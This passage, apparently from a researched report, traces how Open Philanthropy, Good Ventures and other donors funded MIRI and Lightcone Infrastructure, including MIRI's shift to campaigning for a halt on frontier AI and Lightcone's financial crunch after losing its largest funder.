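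| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Much the same pros and cons as before | Committee for Effective Altruism Support |

The 2017 renewal was larger and came sooner than Open Philanthropy had expected. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, this was largely because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very favorably. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more AI grants by then, and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

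Open Philanthropy remained skeptical of the research, based on most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably pay for work that it expects to fail. To use invented figures, a project with a 2% chance of producing benefits worth 100 times its cost is a good investment on average, even though it will probably fail. In practice, it is difficult to tell a 2% chance from a 0.02% chance. One expert's enthusiasm is helpful evidence, but hardly enough to settle the question.

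In June 2018, Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 to fund stipends and guidance for programmers considering a move into AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. The grant fits the 2016 argument that MIRI helped bring people into the field, whatever the value of its theorems.

From 2019, a committee decided how much MIRI received. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* attributes the amount to the "aggregated judgments" of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, which also set the size of grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a community organization. The 2019 grant supplemented the 2017 grant, which was still running, and the total includes money that Open Philanthropy added in November 2019. MIRI planned to spend it on alignment research, a summer fellowship,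 workshops and internships. The write-up contains no new assessment of MIRI's papers, so the larger sums don't show that the research had convinced Open Philanthropy.

The 2020 grant was MIRI's largest to date. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records the foundation's share as $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had just agreed to support Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Open Philanthropy then abandoned the partnership. According to MIRI (2020), other funders covered Delo's share and the size of the grant did not change.

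Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, this gave MIRI about $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had aimed in 2017 to cover about half. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that the funder usually preferred not to exceed that share, partly to protect the independence of the groups it supported. At 60%, MIRI depended on Open Philanthropy more than the funder usually preferred.

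### Did the money change MIRI's agenda?

The money helped MIRI grow. The 2020 figures imply an annual budget of about $7.3 million, more than three times the 2016 level, and MIRI said the 2017 grant would have a major effect on its plans. It is harder to show that the funder changed what MIRI studied.

The machine learning agenda is the best candidate for a decision influenced by Open Philanthropy's money, since Open Philanthropy thought it might view that agenda more favorably than Agent Foundations. MIRI announced the agenda in May 2016 and received its first award that August, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. The award therefore didn't prompt the decision, but MIRI could still have been trying to look more fundable. It had discussed strategy with Open Philanthropy's staff and their predecessors at GiveWell since 2012, when Holden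 Karnofsky published a critique of the institute, and it credited these conversations with refining its views. The arguments in them could also have changed MIRI's mind, and the dates alone can't separate their effect from that of expected money.

MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep much of its research private by default is stronger evidence of its independence. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a volunteer wiki page, MIRI made this decision because it feared that publication could help people build dangerous systems. Its largest funder had asked two years earlier for a case that was easier to evaluate, but secrecy made the work harder for outsiders to evaluate. MIRI also kept its theoretical interests, and in 2018 it published "Embedded Agency", a series about reasoners that are part of the world they reason about.

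Open Philanthropy did not visibly punish this choice. Its next general-support grant came in February 2019, and the one after that was far larger. The committee may have relied on qualities that secrecy did not hide, such as the thoughtfulness and shared values praised in earlier write-ups. MIRI may also have shown the funder unpublished work, as it did with logical induction in 2016.

A surge in cryptocurrency donations in 2017 had made MIRI less dependent on any one funder, and the three-year grant from that October was still paying out when MIRI adopted the policy. An organization with several years of secure income can ignore a funder's preferences more easily than one whose grant is up for renewal. The timing is still evidence that Open Philanthropy did not control MIRI's research, but it can't show what MIRI would have studied without the grants.

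### The last grant

The 2020 award is Open Philanthropy's last known general-support grant to MIRI. A later payment of $50,000 in November 2020 was for AI Impacts, a separate research project, and only passed through MIRI.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have said publicly why its support for MIRI ended, and the published write-ups all date from before then. It may have lost patience with research it had always doubted, or decided that MIRI no longer needed the money after further large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021. MIRI may not have asked for a renewal. MIRI's turn to campaigning probably does not explain the initial gap in funding, because the last grant covered 2020 and 2021 and Yudkowsky's public calls to halt AI development drew wide attention only in 2023.

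## How did MIRI pay for its campaign to halt frontier AI?

MIRI paid for the first three years of its campaign mostly from savings. Most of that money came from two cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, when MIRI was still a research institute with no campaign to fund. Moskovitz gave it $10 million in early 2026, nearly three years after it began arguing for a halt.

### From research to campaigning

MIRI's change of strategy began with a research failure. In 2017 it had started a largely secret project to find new foundations for advanced AI, so that people could understand a system's reasoning and align it. It hoped to avoid relying on gradient descent, the repeated small corrections that train today's neural networks. In December 2020, eight months after Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI its largest grant, Soares wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed" and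 that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, but they were moving too slowly, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive.

Some researchers left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans before asking donors for money. It could afford to wait because it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from other donors that year. It held its next fundraiser five years later.

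For two years MIRI looked for a better plan, continued research on a smaller scale, and published essays on why it thought humanity was in great danger. In 2023 it decided to put policy and communications ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, explained the decision in January 2024. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

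Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. At a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended later that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but chose it because every other plan he knew of looked worse.

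His stated reasons did not include money. A public explanation can leave out motives, but some evidence suggests that MIRI was not trying to please its old funder. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI employee, disagreed with the strategy in a footnote to Bourgon's post. She thought MIRI was better suited to research than to public persuasion. She wanted more technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards, and expected more from convincing decision makers at AI companies than from seeking major new laws within three years. Her proposal resembles the governance research that Coefficient later invited, so MIRI would probably have followed her advice if it had chosen its strategy with that funder in mind. MIRI did set up a technical governance research team, but the team mainly studies how to bring about a halt.

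The campaign's best-known product is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, with anything like current techniques and understanding. In its fundraising appeal that winter, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and that members of Congress had said it affected their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. Its governance team published a draft treaty at the same time, and Bourgon testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee shortly before the appeal.

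### The 2021 gifts

An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI 3,001 units of MKR, a token that lets holders vote on how the lending project MakerDAO operates. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. On May 12, 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, unexpectedly gave 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The two gifts totaled just under $20 million, almost three years of spending at MIRI's 2021 rate. The anonymous investor, who had also given about $1 million in 2017, replaced Open Philanthropy as MIRI's largest supporter to date.

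MIRI's revenue rose from $7.8 million in 2020 to $25.6 million in 2021, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The two gifts made up 78% of the 2021 revenue. Most of the rest probably came from Open Philanthropy's last large grant.

The anonymous investor limited how fast MIRI could spend the money. It could use at most $2.5 million in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 from 2025. The gift therefore worked like a five-year grant that covered more than a third of MIRI's spending in each of the first four years. (The accounts for 2025 show a slightly larger final release, $6,085,297. MIRI probably recorded the tokens at their value on arrival and then sold them for about half a million dollars less.)

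The limit never seems to have constrained MIRI's spending, because its unrestricted reserves were about $9 million or more at the end of every year from 2022. The limit also applied only to when MIRI could spend the gift. MIRI announced no condition on the gift's purpose, and its auditors listed the balance only as "time restricted", so MIRI could spend the money on either a campaign or mathematics.

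Neither donor is known to have intended to pay for a campaign, so it mattered that MIRI could spend the gifts freely. MIRI described Buterin's ether as a contribution to its research program, although five months earlier it had announced that its main project had failed, and it had not yet settled on new plans. If either donor had restricted the gift to alignment research, MIRI would have needed other money for much of what it did from 2023.

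### Living on reserves

The table shows how MIRI's finances changed after the windfall. The 2022 figures come from MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024), the 2023 and 2024 figures from its *Financial Statements* (2025), and the 2025 figures from its *Financial Statements* for that year. Total spending includes management and fundraising. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed, so they slightly exceed the money it could spend.

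| Year | Gifts and grants | Investment result | Research spending | Outreach spending | Total spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.60M | −$2.14M | $3.58M | $0.19M | $5.36M | $23.76M |
| 2023 | $1.20M | $1.54M | $5.10M | $0.95M | $7.08M | $19.66M |
| 2024 | $0.60M | $1.42M | $3.25M | $1.76M | $6.48M | $15.24M |
| 2025 | $2.29M | $1.79M | $1.76M | $3.80M | $7.66M | $12.37M |

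Outreach spending grew about twentyfold in three years and overtook research spending in 2025. These categories understate the shift toward campaigning, because MIRI counts most of its governance team's work on a halt as research. Much of the increase in 2025 paid for the book and its launch. Advertising rose from $250 to $350,309, and payments to outside contractors for outreach rose from about $101,000 to $989,000. The notes to the accounts still describe MIRI's work as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

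MIRI recorded $377,593 from book sales and royalties in 2025, but wrote in its appeal that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

From 2022 to 2024, gifts and grants covered only 18% of MIRI's spending. Very little of this money was available for the campaign. In 2023 and 2024 combined, MIRI received about $566,000 in unrestricted gifts and grants, enough to cover roughly one month's spending. Most of the other grants were restricted, probably in many cases because they were for AI Impacts, whose money MIRI also handled.

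MIRI was hardly asking donors for money, spending $22,430 on fundraising in 2024, so these low figures don't show that donors disliked the campaign. It may have lost some former supporters when it changed course, but the accounts don't distinguish them from people who weren't asked to give.

Investment gains helped fill the gap. MIRI kept most of its reserves in stocks and bonds, which lost $2.1 million in 2022 and then gained $4.8 million over the next three years, more than the $4.1 million MIRI received in gifts and grants in those three years. Most of the invested money came from the 2021 gifts, so much of the investment income did too.

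MIRI canceled a fundraiser planned for late 2024 because it still had just over two years of reserves, the minimum it tries to hold. At the time, it expected to end the year with $16 million and to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025. According to its audited figures, MIRI ended 2024 with $15 million in cash, investments and other financial assets, and spent $7.7 million in 2025. At that rate, its reserves would last slightly less than two years.

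In the same update, MIRI said it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also support communications and policy. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, because the argument was simpler and AI risk had become a mainstream subject. If fundraising turned out to be harder, MIRI would have to change its plans drastically and scale back. By then it had been hiring for the campaign for a year, so it had committed to the strategy before knowing whether funders would support it.

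### The December 2025 fundraiser

A year later MIRI needed donors again. It expected to have $10 million left at the end of 2025 and projected spending about $8 million in 2026, or possibly more than $10 million if it grew quickly. To have two years of reserves, or $16 million, it set a fundraising goal of $6 million. SFF had promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations, which left $4.4 million to raise from other donors. MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million to pay for more staff and more experiments.

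Donors gave $1,802,437 to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The full match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) brought the total to $3,402,437, or 57% of the $6 million goal. MIRI still called it its most successful fundraiser ever.

Most of the money, $1,287,584, arrived on or after December 25, including $582,427 on December 31. Before December 25, MIRI had received $514,853, less than a third of what it needed for the full match. Its first count in January came to just over $1.6 million, barely enough to secure the match, and it found the rest later as it reconciled late checks, employer contributions and similar payments.

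MIRI estimated that about 350 people and organizations had donated. The 155 returning donors supplied 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each, while the 195 new donors averaged about $3,500. The true averages are probably lower, because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one. About 50 individuals gave roughly $5,000 or more.

Some supporters from MIRI's research years were willing to pay for a campaign, and the campaign had also attracted new people. But MIRI was spending about $7.7 million a year, and its best fundraiser, including matching funds, covered only about five months of that. MIRI suggested that a fall in cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 had hurt donations, since cryptocurrency holders had often supported it in boom years.

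MIRI's preferences about donors may also have limited what it could raise. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the appeal, a commenter asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets from the previous few years. A MIRI employee, speaking unofficially, replied that the organization mainly sought donors who would trust it to try unusual projects, many of which would fail, and that people who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less. In another reply, someone pointed out that other organizations with changeable plans still have to answer questions about their record.

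A funder that compares many applicants needs that kind of record, and Open Philanthropy had asked for something similar in 2016. MIRI preferred to stay free to change plans, as it had done in 2023, even if fewer people were willing to fund it.

### The large gifts of 2026

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its fundraising goal. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page identifies the donor as an Ethereum investor, and as a different person from the one who gave the MKR tokens in 2021. The gift brought the total raised to $6.3 million, slightly more than MIRI's goal. Moskovitz's $10 million arrived shortly afterward.

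MIRI wrote that these donations together had "roughly tripled" its reserves. Measured against the $10 million it expected to hold without a fundraiser, its reserves grew by a factor of about 2.6. The next table uses that forecast and MIRI's 2026 budget range to show how much each source added to its runway.

| Money counted | Reserves | Runway at $8M a year | Runway at $10M a year |
|---|---|---|---|
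| Expected reserves at the end of 2025 | $10.0M | 15 months | 12 months |
| Plus the fundraiser and SFF match | $13.4M | 20 months | 16 months |
| Plus the anonymous $2.9M | $16.3M | 24 months | 20 months |
| Plus Moskovitz's $10M | $26.3M | 39 months | 32 months |

MIRI had already reached its two-year target, at the budget it thought most likely, before Moskovitz's gift. The gift added 12 to 15 months of funding and allowed MIRI to hire more confidently. Even without any of the 2026 gifts, MIRI could have continued until the second half of 2027 at $8 million a year, or longer if it had grown less.

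In 2023, MIRI chose to campaign for a halt. It built its new teams in 2024 and published the book in 2025. The two large gifts came afterward, so receiving them could not have led MIRI to choose this strategy. MIRI could in theory have been hoping for such gifts, but in its public updates in 2024 and 2025 it said it was uncertain whether donors would support the new work at all.

### Could MIRI have changed course without the windfall?

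MIRI began 2023, the year it chose its new strategy, with $23.8 million, enough for more than three years at that year's spending of $7.1 million. The table below estimates what MIRI would have had without the two 2021 gifts. It subtracts the gifts, $19.97 million, from MIRI's net assets and assumes that spending and other income stayed the same. The last column leaves out investment results from 2022 on, because a smaller reserve would have had smaller gains and losses.

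| End of year | Actual net assets | Without the 2021 gifts | Without the gifts or investment results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $29.6M | $9.6M | $9.6M |
| 2022 | $23.8M | $3.8M | $5.9M |
| 2023 | $19.7M | −$0.3M | $0.3M |
| 2024 | $15.2M | −$4.7M | −$5.6M |

Under both assumptions, MIRI would have run out of money around the end of 2023, just before Bourgon announced the new strategy. At the start of 2023 it would have had only six to ten months of runway at its actual rate of spending. By the end of 2024, when MIRI reported $16 million in reserves and more than two years of runway, it would have had a deficit of about $5 million. So it could not have followed the same path without the gifts or another large source of money.

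A poorer MIRI could have cut its research staff sooner, since it had already lost faith in its main project. If it had spent $3.5 million a year from 2022, a little over half of its actual average, the same gifts and grants would have left it with about $2.5 million at the end of 2024 and kept it open into 2026. It could have afforded a small campaign on that budget, because outreach cost less than $1 million in 2023. But it would have had to choose between the campaign and most of its remaining research, and it would have had much less money for the book.

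MIRI would also have asked for donations earlier. Three more fundraisers like the one in December 2025, even without matching funds, would have raised $5.4 million and just about covered the shortfall at the end of 2024. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the 2025 fundraiser followed a bestselling book, while one in 2022 would have followed a failed research project and a crash in cryptocurrency prices.

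Open Philanthropy was the most obvious source of help for MIRI in 2022. Its last large grant had just ended, and two more years at the same rate would have brought in $8.8 million, more than enough to close MIRI's funding gap. But MIRI would have had to apply while its research was in disarray, to a funder already worried about its public statements, and might still have been waiting for a decision when Yudkowsky's article appeared in TIME. Open Philanthropy might have paid anyway, as it had before. It might also have asked MIRI to keep to research or refused to renew, and MIRI would then have had to weigh its new strategy against its survival. MIRI avoided that choice because it had $20 million from other donors.

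## Why did Lightcone lose its largest funder, and how did it stay open?

Lightcone lost its largest funder in two steps. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped supporting most of Lightcone's work apart from LessWrong, and in 2024 Good Ventures ruled out paying for LessWrong as well. Unlike MIRI, which had large reserves when its Open Philanthropy grants ended, Lightcone had a large mortgage and a legal dispute with a bankrupt donor. In late 2025 it had less than a month of runway.

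### The two withdrawals

Lightcone's staff revived LessWrong in the late 2010s and started the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. In 2021 they also began working on physical meeting places. They ran an office in Berkeley for a year or two, then bought a hotel there for $16.5 million, renovated it for about $6 million and opened it as Lighthaven.

Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone $4.5 million in 2022. In 2023, it recommended two more grants, worth $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects". The remaining $370,000 was an exit grant for Lightcone's other work. Lightcone had recently been spending about $8 million a year, so the exit grant equaled about two and a half weeks of its total spending.

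The other work included software for distributing grants. Lightcone had helped build the system SFF uses to combine its evaluators' recommendations, and it wanted to offer something similar to new donors through Lightspeed Grants. Habryka, Lightcone's head, had the strong impression that his grantmakers at Open Philanthropy thought this work was a waste of time and money. He conceded that it wasn't crazy to expect Tallinn, whose money the software distributed, to pay for it, but he largely stopped working on Lightspeed after the refusal.

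Good Ventures announced its withdrawal from some sub-causes in June 2024, at least six months after this first cut. Habryka has since argued on a podcast that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. The grant write-up gives no reason for the 2023 decision, but if Habryka is right about the dates, the decision may have had more to do with the staff's opinion of Lightcone's projects than with the donors' concerns.

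Good Ventures said in its announcement that it wanted to support fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in more and had time to engage with. Berger, who relayed the news for Open Philanthropy, apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise. Neither organization published a list of the abandoned sub-causes, but forum users pieced together a partial one. It included wild animal and invertebrate welfare, and research on whether AI systems could have moral status, known as "digital minds".

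The item that affected Lightcone was "rationality community building". The rationality community is the network of people around LessWrong who try to reason more clearly, many of whom worry about AI. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Habryka's explanation, from late 2024, that Good Ventures would accept no more recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka wrote that the rule covered almost any organization that did some rationality community building, even if there was a strong case for its other work. He found the exact boundaries unclear, but thought Lightcone was "solidly out".

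### Who wrote what

Moskovitz and Habryka argued about the decision at length in the comments on Berger's announcement. Moskovitz later deleted his forum account, so his comments now appear as anonymous. At least one other participant's comments are also anonymous.

Saved copies of Moskovitz's profile page show that he wrote several important comments. One copy lists a comment about the rationality community's norms and one telling Habryka not to treat everyone at Open Philanthropy as having the same opinion. Another copy includes his statements that he thought the abandoned areas were generally valuable and that he hoped for more funders. We can tell he wrote other comments because people replied to him by name, or because the writer describes his own grants and his seat on Open Philanthropy's board. Habryka's comments are easy to identify because he writes about running Lightcone and applying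 for its grants.

Both men were fairly polite given how strongly they disagreed. Habryka called Moskovitz smart and said they cared about many of the same things, but also told him that he was causing "pretty huge harm for the world". Moskovitz joked that he could confirm Habryka disliked the funder especially, and later apologized for putting words in his mouth.

### Why Good Ventures withdrew

Habryka's explanation was mainly about reputation. His best guess was that Moskovitz and Tuna disliked things that could damage their public image or were "weird" in ways that might cause them other problems. On the podcast he added that a project had to be obviously safe for their reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with the donors to argue for exceptions.

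Moskovitz said this guess was "basically right", although he thought the costs fell on the whole effective altruism movement, not only the couple. Work on digital minds, for example, might lead people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. When readers took his agreement as an admission that he was protecting his image, he retracted it in a note. He said he had meant to agree with the broader part of Habryka's guess, about costs other than reputation. He later called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame".

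Another commenter pointed out that most of the movement's bad press over the previous year had concerned areas that Good Ventures planned to keep funding. This is evidence that reputation was not the only motive, since a donor who only wanted to avoid bad publicity would have cut those areas first. But Moskovitz did not deny that publicity mattered, and replied that he came from the "less is less" school of PR.

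Moskovitz himself talked more about his limited energy and attention, which he considered scarcer than money. He also complained that forum users debated every decision he explained, which he summed up as "give an inch, fight a mile", so he said he would explain less. Some readers were skeptical, and one asked why a small program on digital minds should take more of a donor's attention than technical AI safety, on which Good Ventures was spending far more.

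His sense of responsibility helps answer that question, at least for Lightcone. He wrote that he no longer wanted to wake up and learn that he had paid for a platform for "somebody I personally loathe". A research lab with a few dozen employees rarely creates that problem, but LessWrong publishes thousands of people, and outside groups organize most of the events at Lighthaven. Even if the grant is small, a donor who feels answerable for every guest has many people to keep track of.

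Moskovitz had once suggested distancing himself from such grants by endowing an independent organization that would choose its own, but his team told him that critics would still blame him for its choices. He agreed because of an experience in San Francisco. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney, in work unrelated to the grant. Many residents held Moskovitz responsible for Boudin, although Moskovitz said he had not voted for him.

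Moskovitz objected in particular to what the rationality community calls "decoupling", which means judging a person's argument on one subject separately from their other opinions. He thought this norm made room for extreme views, even at events that other groups hosted. Habryka replied that the community was very selective about whom it respected and refused to dismiss people on every subject because of an unpopular opinion on one.

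A later forum commenter, who admitted knowing little of the background, thought Moskovitz was objecting to racism in the community and that talk of reputation obscured a moral disagreement. Moskovitz did not say this in the discussion, but his remark about people he loathed suggests that his objection was moral as well as practical.

Moskovitz expressed much less doubt about the value of the work, and thought the abandoned areas were all generally valuable, at least in expectation. He wrote of the rationality community, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it appeared to do more good than harm. When Habryka asked him to let Open Philanthropy judge whether Lightcone reduced AI risk, he answered, "I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." He and Tuna had first tried to remove individual grants, but he could not tell in advance which ones he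 would regret.

Moskovitz's sense of responsibility is the best single explanation of the 2024 decision, because it explains why he gave up work he believed was useful and why he excluded a whole community instead of rejecting bad grants one at a time. It is also the most flattering explanation for him. Concern for his reputation would have led to much the same decision, and his own comments can't show how much each motive contributed.

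### More funders and the October 2025 update

Moskovitz and Habryka agreed that the field needed more large donors. Moskovitz hoped that a more diverse group would share the financial costs and other burdens. The arrival of the FTX Future Fund, a large charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had encouraged him, but the exchange collapsed in 2022. He wrote that "Tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true. He offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board if that would help it attract other donors.

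Habryka's specific grievance was the refusal to fund Lightspeed. He also doubted that a new donor could work through Open Philanthropy without its staff worrying about Moskovitz's reputation. He suggested that anyone giving more than about $200 million should hire some of those staff and set up a separate organization. Moskovitz said he regretted the lost time, accepted much of the responsibility for it, and promised to try to reduce the chilling effect of his decisions.

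In October 2025, an update to the original announcement partly reversed the withdrawal. Good Ventures was now willing to consider recommendations on digital minds and, case by case, on a wider range of work on right-of-center AI policy and long-term questions about the future. The update did not mention rationality community building. That winter, Habryka wrote that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still seemed to have "some kind of blacklist" that covered Lightcone.

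### What Open Philanthropy's staff thought

Habryka has repeatedly told potential donors that the Open Philanthropy staff who evaluated Lightcone wanted to fund it. In the 2024 appeal that Pollock quotes, he wrote that, as far as he knew, most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety and existential risk thought LessWrong was "very much worth funding" and Lightcone's other projects "at least promising". A year later he wrote that the Coefficient staff responsible thought Lightcone was probably still highly cost-effective, but could not recommend grants because of their funders' political and reputational constraints.

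Eli Rose, who had worked on several of these grants, gave his own opinion in a public comment on the 2024 appeal. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for building the AI safety field and would probably remain so for some years. He also thought people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best donation options.

But Rose was more reserved than Habryka. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects and doubted some of those on Habryka's wish list. He suspected that each extra dollar for LessWrong achieved less than the last, because users write most of the content. He guessed that this effect was three to ten times steeper than for many other grantees, though he called the number "very made-up". He also wrote that Good Ventures had exited before Open Philanthropy decided whether to renew Lightcone's funding, and that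 he wasn't sure what it would have decided.

His favorable view rested partly on two surveys that Open Philanthropy ran among people it thought were doing especially promising work. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. From the first survey, Open Philanthropy estimated how much various organizations had spent for each point of impact on these people's careers. LessWrong had spent $46 a point, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Among the organizations Habryka listed, only SPARC, an educational program that relied mostly on volunteers, had spent less, at $9.

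In a 2023 survey, about 40 respondents named LessWrong, not counting Yudkowsky's writing, among the four influences that had mattered most to them, and about 15 named Lightcone's other work. Similarly, the 2023 grants continued to support LessWrong but ended support for most of Lightcone's other work. The survey came too early to measure the effects of Lighthaven, though. Rose warned that it would also miss most of the harm an organization did, because people whom LessWrong had put off AI safety were unlikely to take it.

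Berger confirmed the central part of Habryka's account, writing that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy on the costs and benefits of the 2024 decision. The public statements therefore show that the donors overruled or preempted their staff on LessWrong. The staff might still have declined to fund Lighthaven or the grantmaking software, since the exit grant suggests that they did not want to fund them in 2023.

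### Was this a dispute over strategy?

Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about what a donor is responsible for. Habryka thought that a good discussion platform would nearly always host people its creators found despicable, and that the public would not hold every grant against a billionaire, but Moskovitz had found that it did. Very little of their argument was about how to make AI safe. Habryka asked Moskovitz to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, a priority they shared, and Moskovitz did not answer that LessWrong had the wrong approach or was too willing to slow AI development.

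Habryka, in turn, disagreed with the funder's strategy and thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". He also believed that by avoiding certain associations and conclusions, the funder was in practice telling researchers which answers they could reach. For example, he argued that people worked on digital minds because they thought the subject would affect how humans should control AI, so a ban on it was also a judgment about AI strategy.

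Lightcone did its best-known work on AI risk after the withdrawals. In 2025 it designed the website for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might develop over the following years, and produced online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Neither project can explain why Good Ventures left in 2024. Lightcone is a dissenting organization because its largest funder stopped supporting it, but the funder was not punishing it for a campaign. Its case is therefore weak evidence about how Moskovitz would treat a group that simply disagreed with him about AI policy.

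### Debts and cuts

At about the same time, Lightcone also lost the FTX Future Fund, which had been one of its three biggest funders, along with Open Philanthropy and SFF. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate tried to recover past donations. According to the appeal that Pollock quotes, Lightcone returned about half of what it had received and spent another 15% on legal fees, so it kept about a third. Habryka said the case took up most of his energy in 2023.

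Tallinn provided $1.7 million toward the settlement, partly as an advance on future donations. To recover the advance, he pays Lightcone only half of what SFF's evaluators recommend until the withheld money totals $1.29 million. SFF also doesn't let evaluators recommend money for their friends, which Habryka estimated had historically excluded about half of them from considering Lightcone. SFF remained Lightcone's most important institutional funder, but could not easily make up for the loss of the other two.

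Individual donors helped Lightcone through 2023. Buterin and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone also sought $1 million on Manifund to establish itself as an independent charity, but raised only $82,005.

Habryka said Lightcone had gone from spending $8 million a year to spending $3 million. The lower figure probably leaves out costs that Lighthaven's customers cover. Lightcone kept its core team to about six or seven people and aimed to pay them roughly 70% of what Habryka thought they could earn in industry. Some readers still thought Lightcone was too expensive. One calculated an average salary of about $230,000 and asked why the staff didn't halve their pay to keep the organization open. Mikhail Samin, who advised people not to donate, argued that LessWrong could run on much less money than Lightcone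 was spending.

### Earned income

Lighthaven brings in a lot of money but also costs a lot to run. The table shows how much of Lightcone's 2025 spending donors had to cover, using Habryka's rounded figures.

| Activity | Spending | Program revenue | Covered by donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven, including $1M of mortgage interest | $3.6M | $3.2M | $0.4M |
| LessWrong and other projects, after any revenue | $1.7M | — | $1.7M |
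| Mortgage interest postponed from the year before | $1.0M | — | $1.0M |
| Total | $6.3M | $3.2M | $3.1M |

Lighthaven would have run a surplus of about $600,000 in 2025 without interest payments, but with them it needed a subsidy. Lightcone was also paying about $300,000 a year in property tax on the venue, which it hoped to recover by qualifying for a charitable exemption. Selling Lighthaven would end these costs, but LessWrong would still need more than $1 million a year from donors.

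LessWrong could not support itself through advertising, which Habryka estimated in 2024 would bring in about $40,000 a year. Lightcone earned about $100,000 for its work on *AI 2027*, but Habryka said it had spent more than that on salaries for the project.

Lighthaven also depended heavily on income from one customer, MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. MATS rented space there for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the venue's revenue, before deciding to move to its own premises. Habryka expected other customers to pay more per day and forecast slightly higher revenue in 2026, though he warned that replacing MATS would take time.

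### Two public fundraisers

In late 2024 Lightcone asked the public for about $3 million, enough for a year's operations and the postponed interest payment. It raised just over $2 million. To cover the remaining $1 million, Habryka looked into borrowing against a neighboring building that Lightcone owned, but banks offered poor terms. In mid-2025 SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a pooled fund for effective altruism projects, provided more money, and Lightcone made the interest payment without a loan.

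Lightcone began its next fundraiser with less than a month's money in the bank. Habryka wanted $3 million and said $2 million would keep Lightcone running as before. If it raised less than about $1.4 million, he expected to close the organization, sell Lighthaven and find another home for LessWrong's archive. SFF offered to add 12.5% to donations of up to $2.6 million. The rate would have been 25% if Tallinn had not been withholding half of SFF's support to recover his advance.

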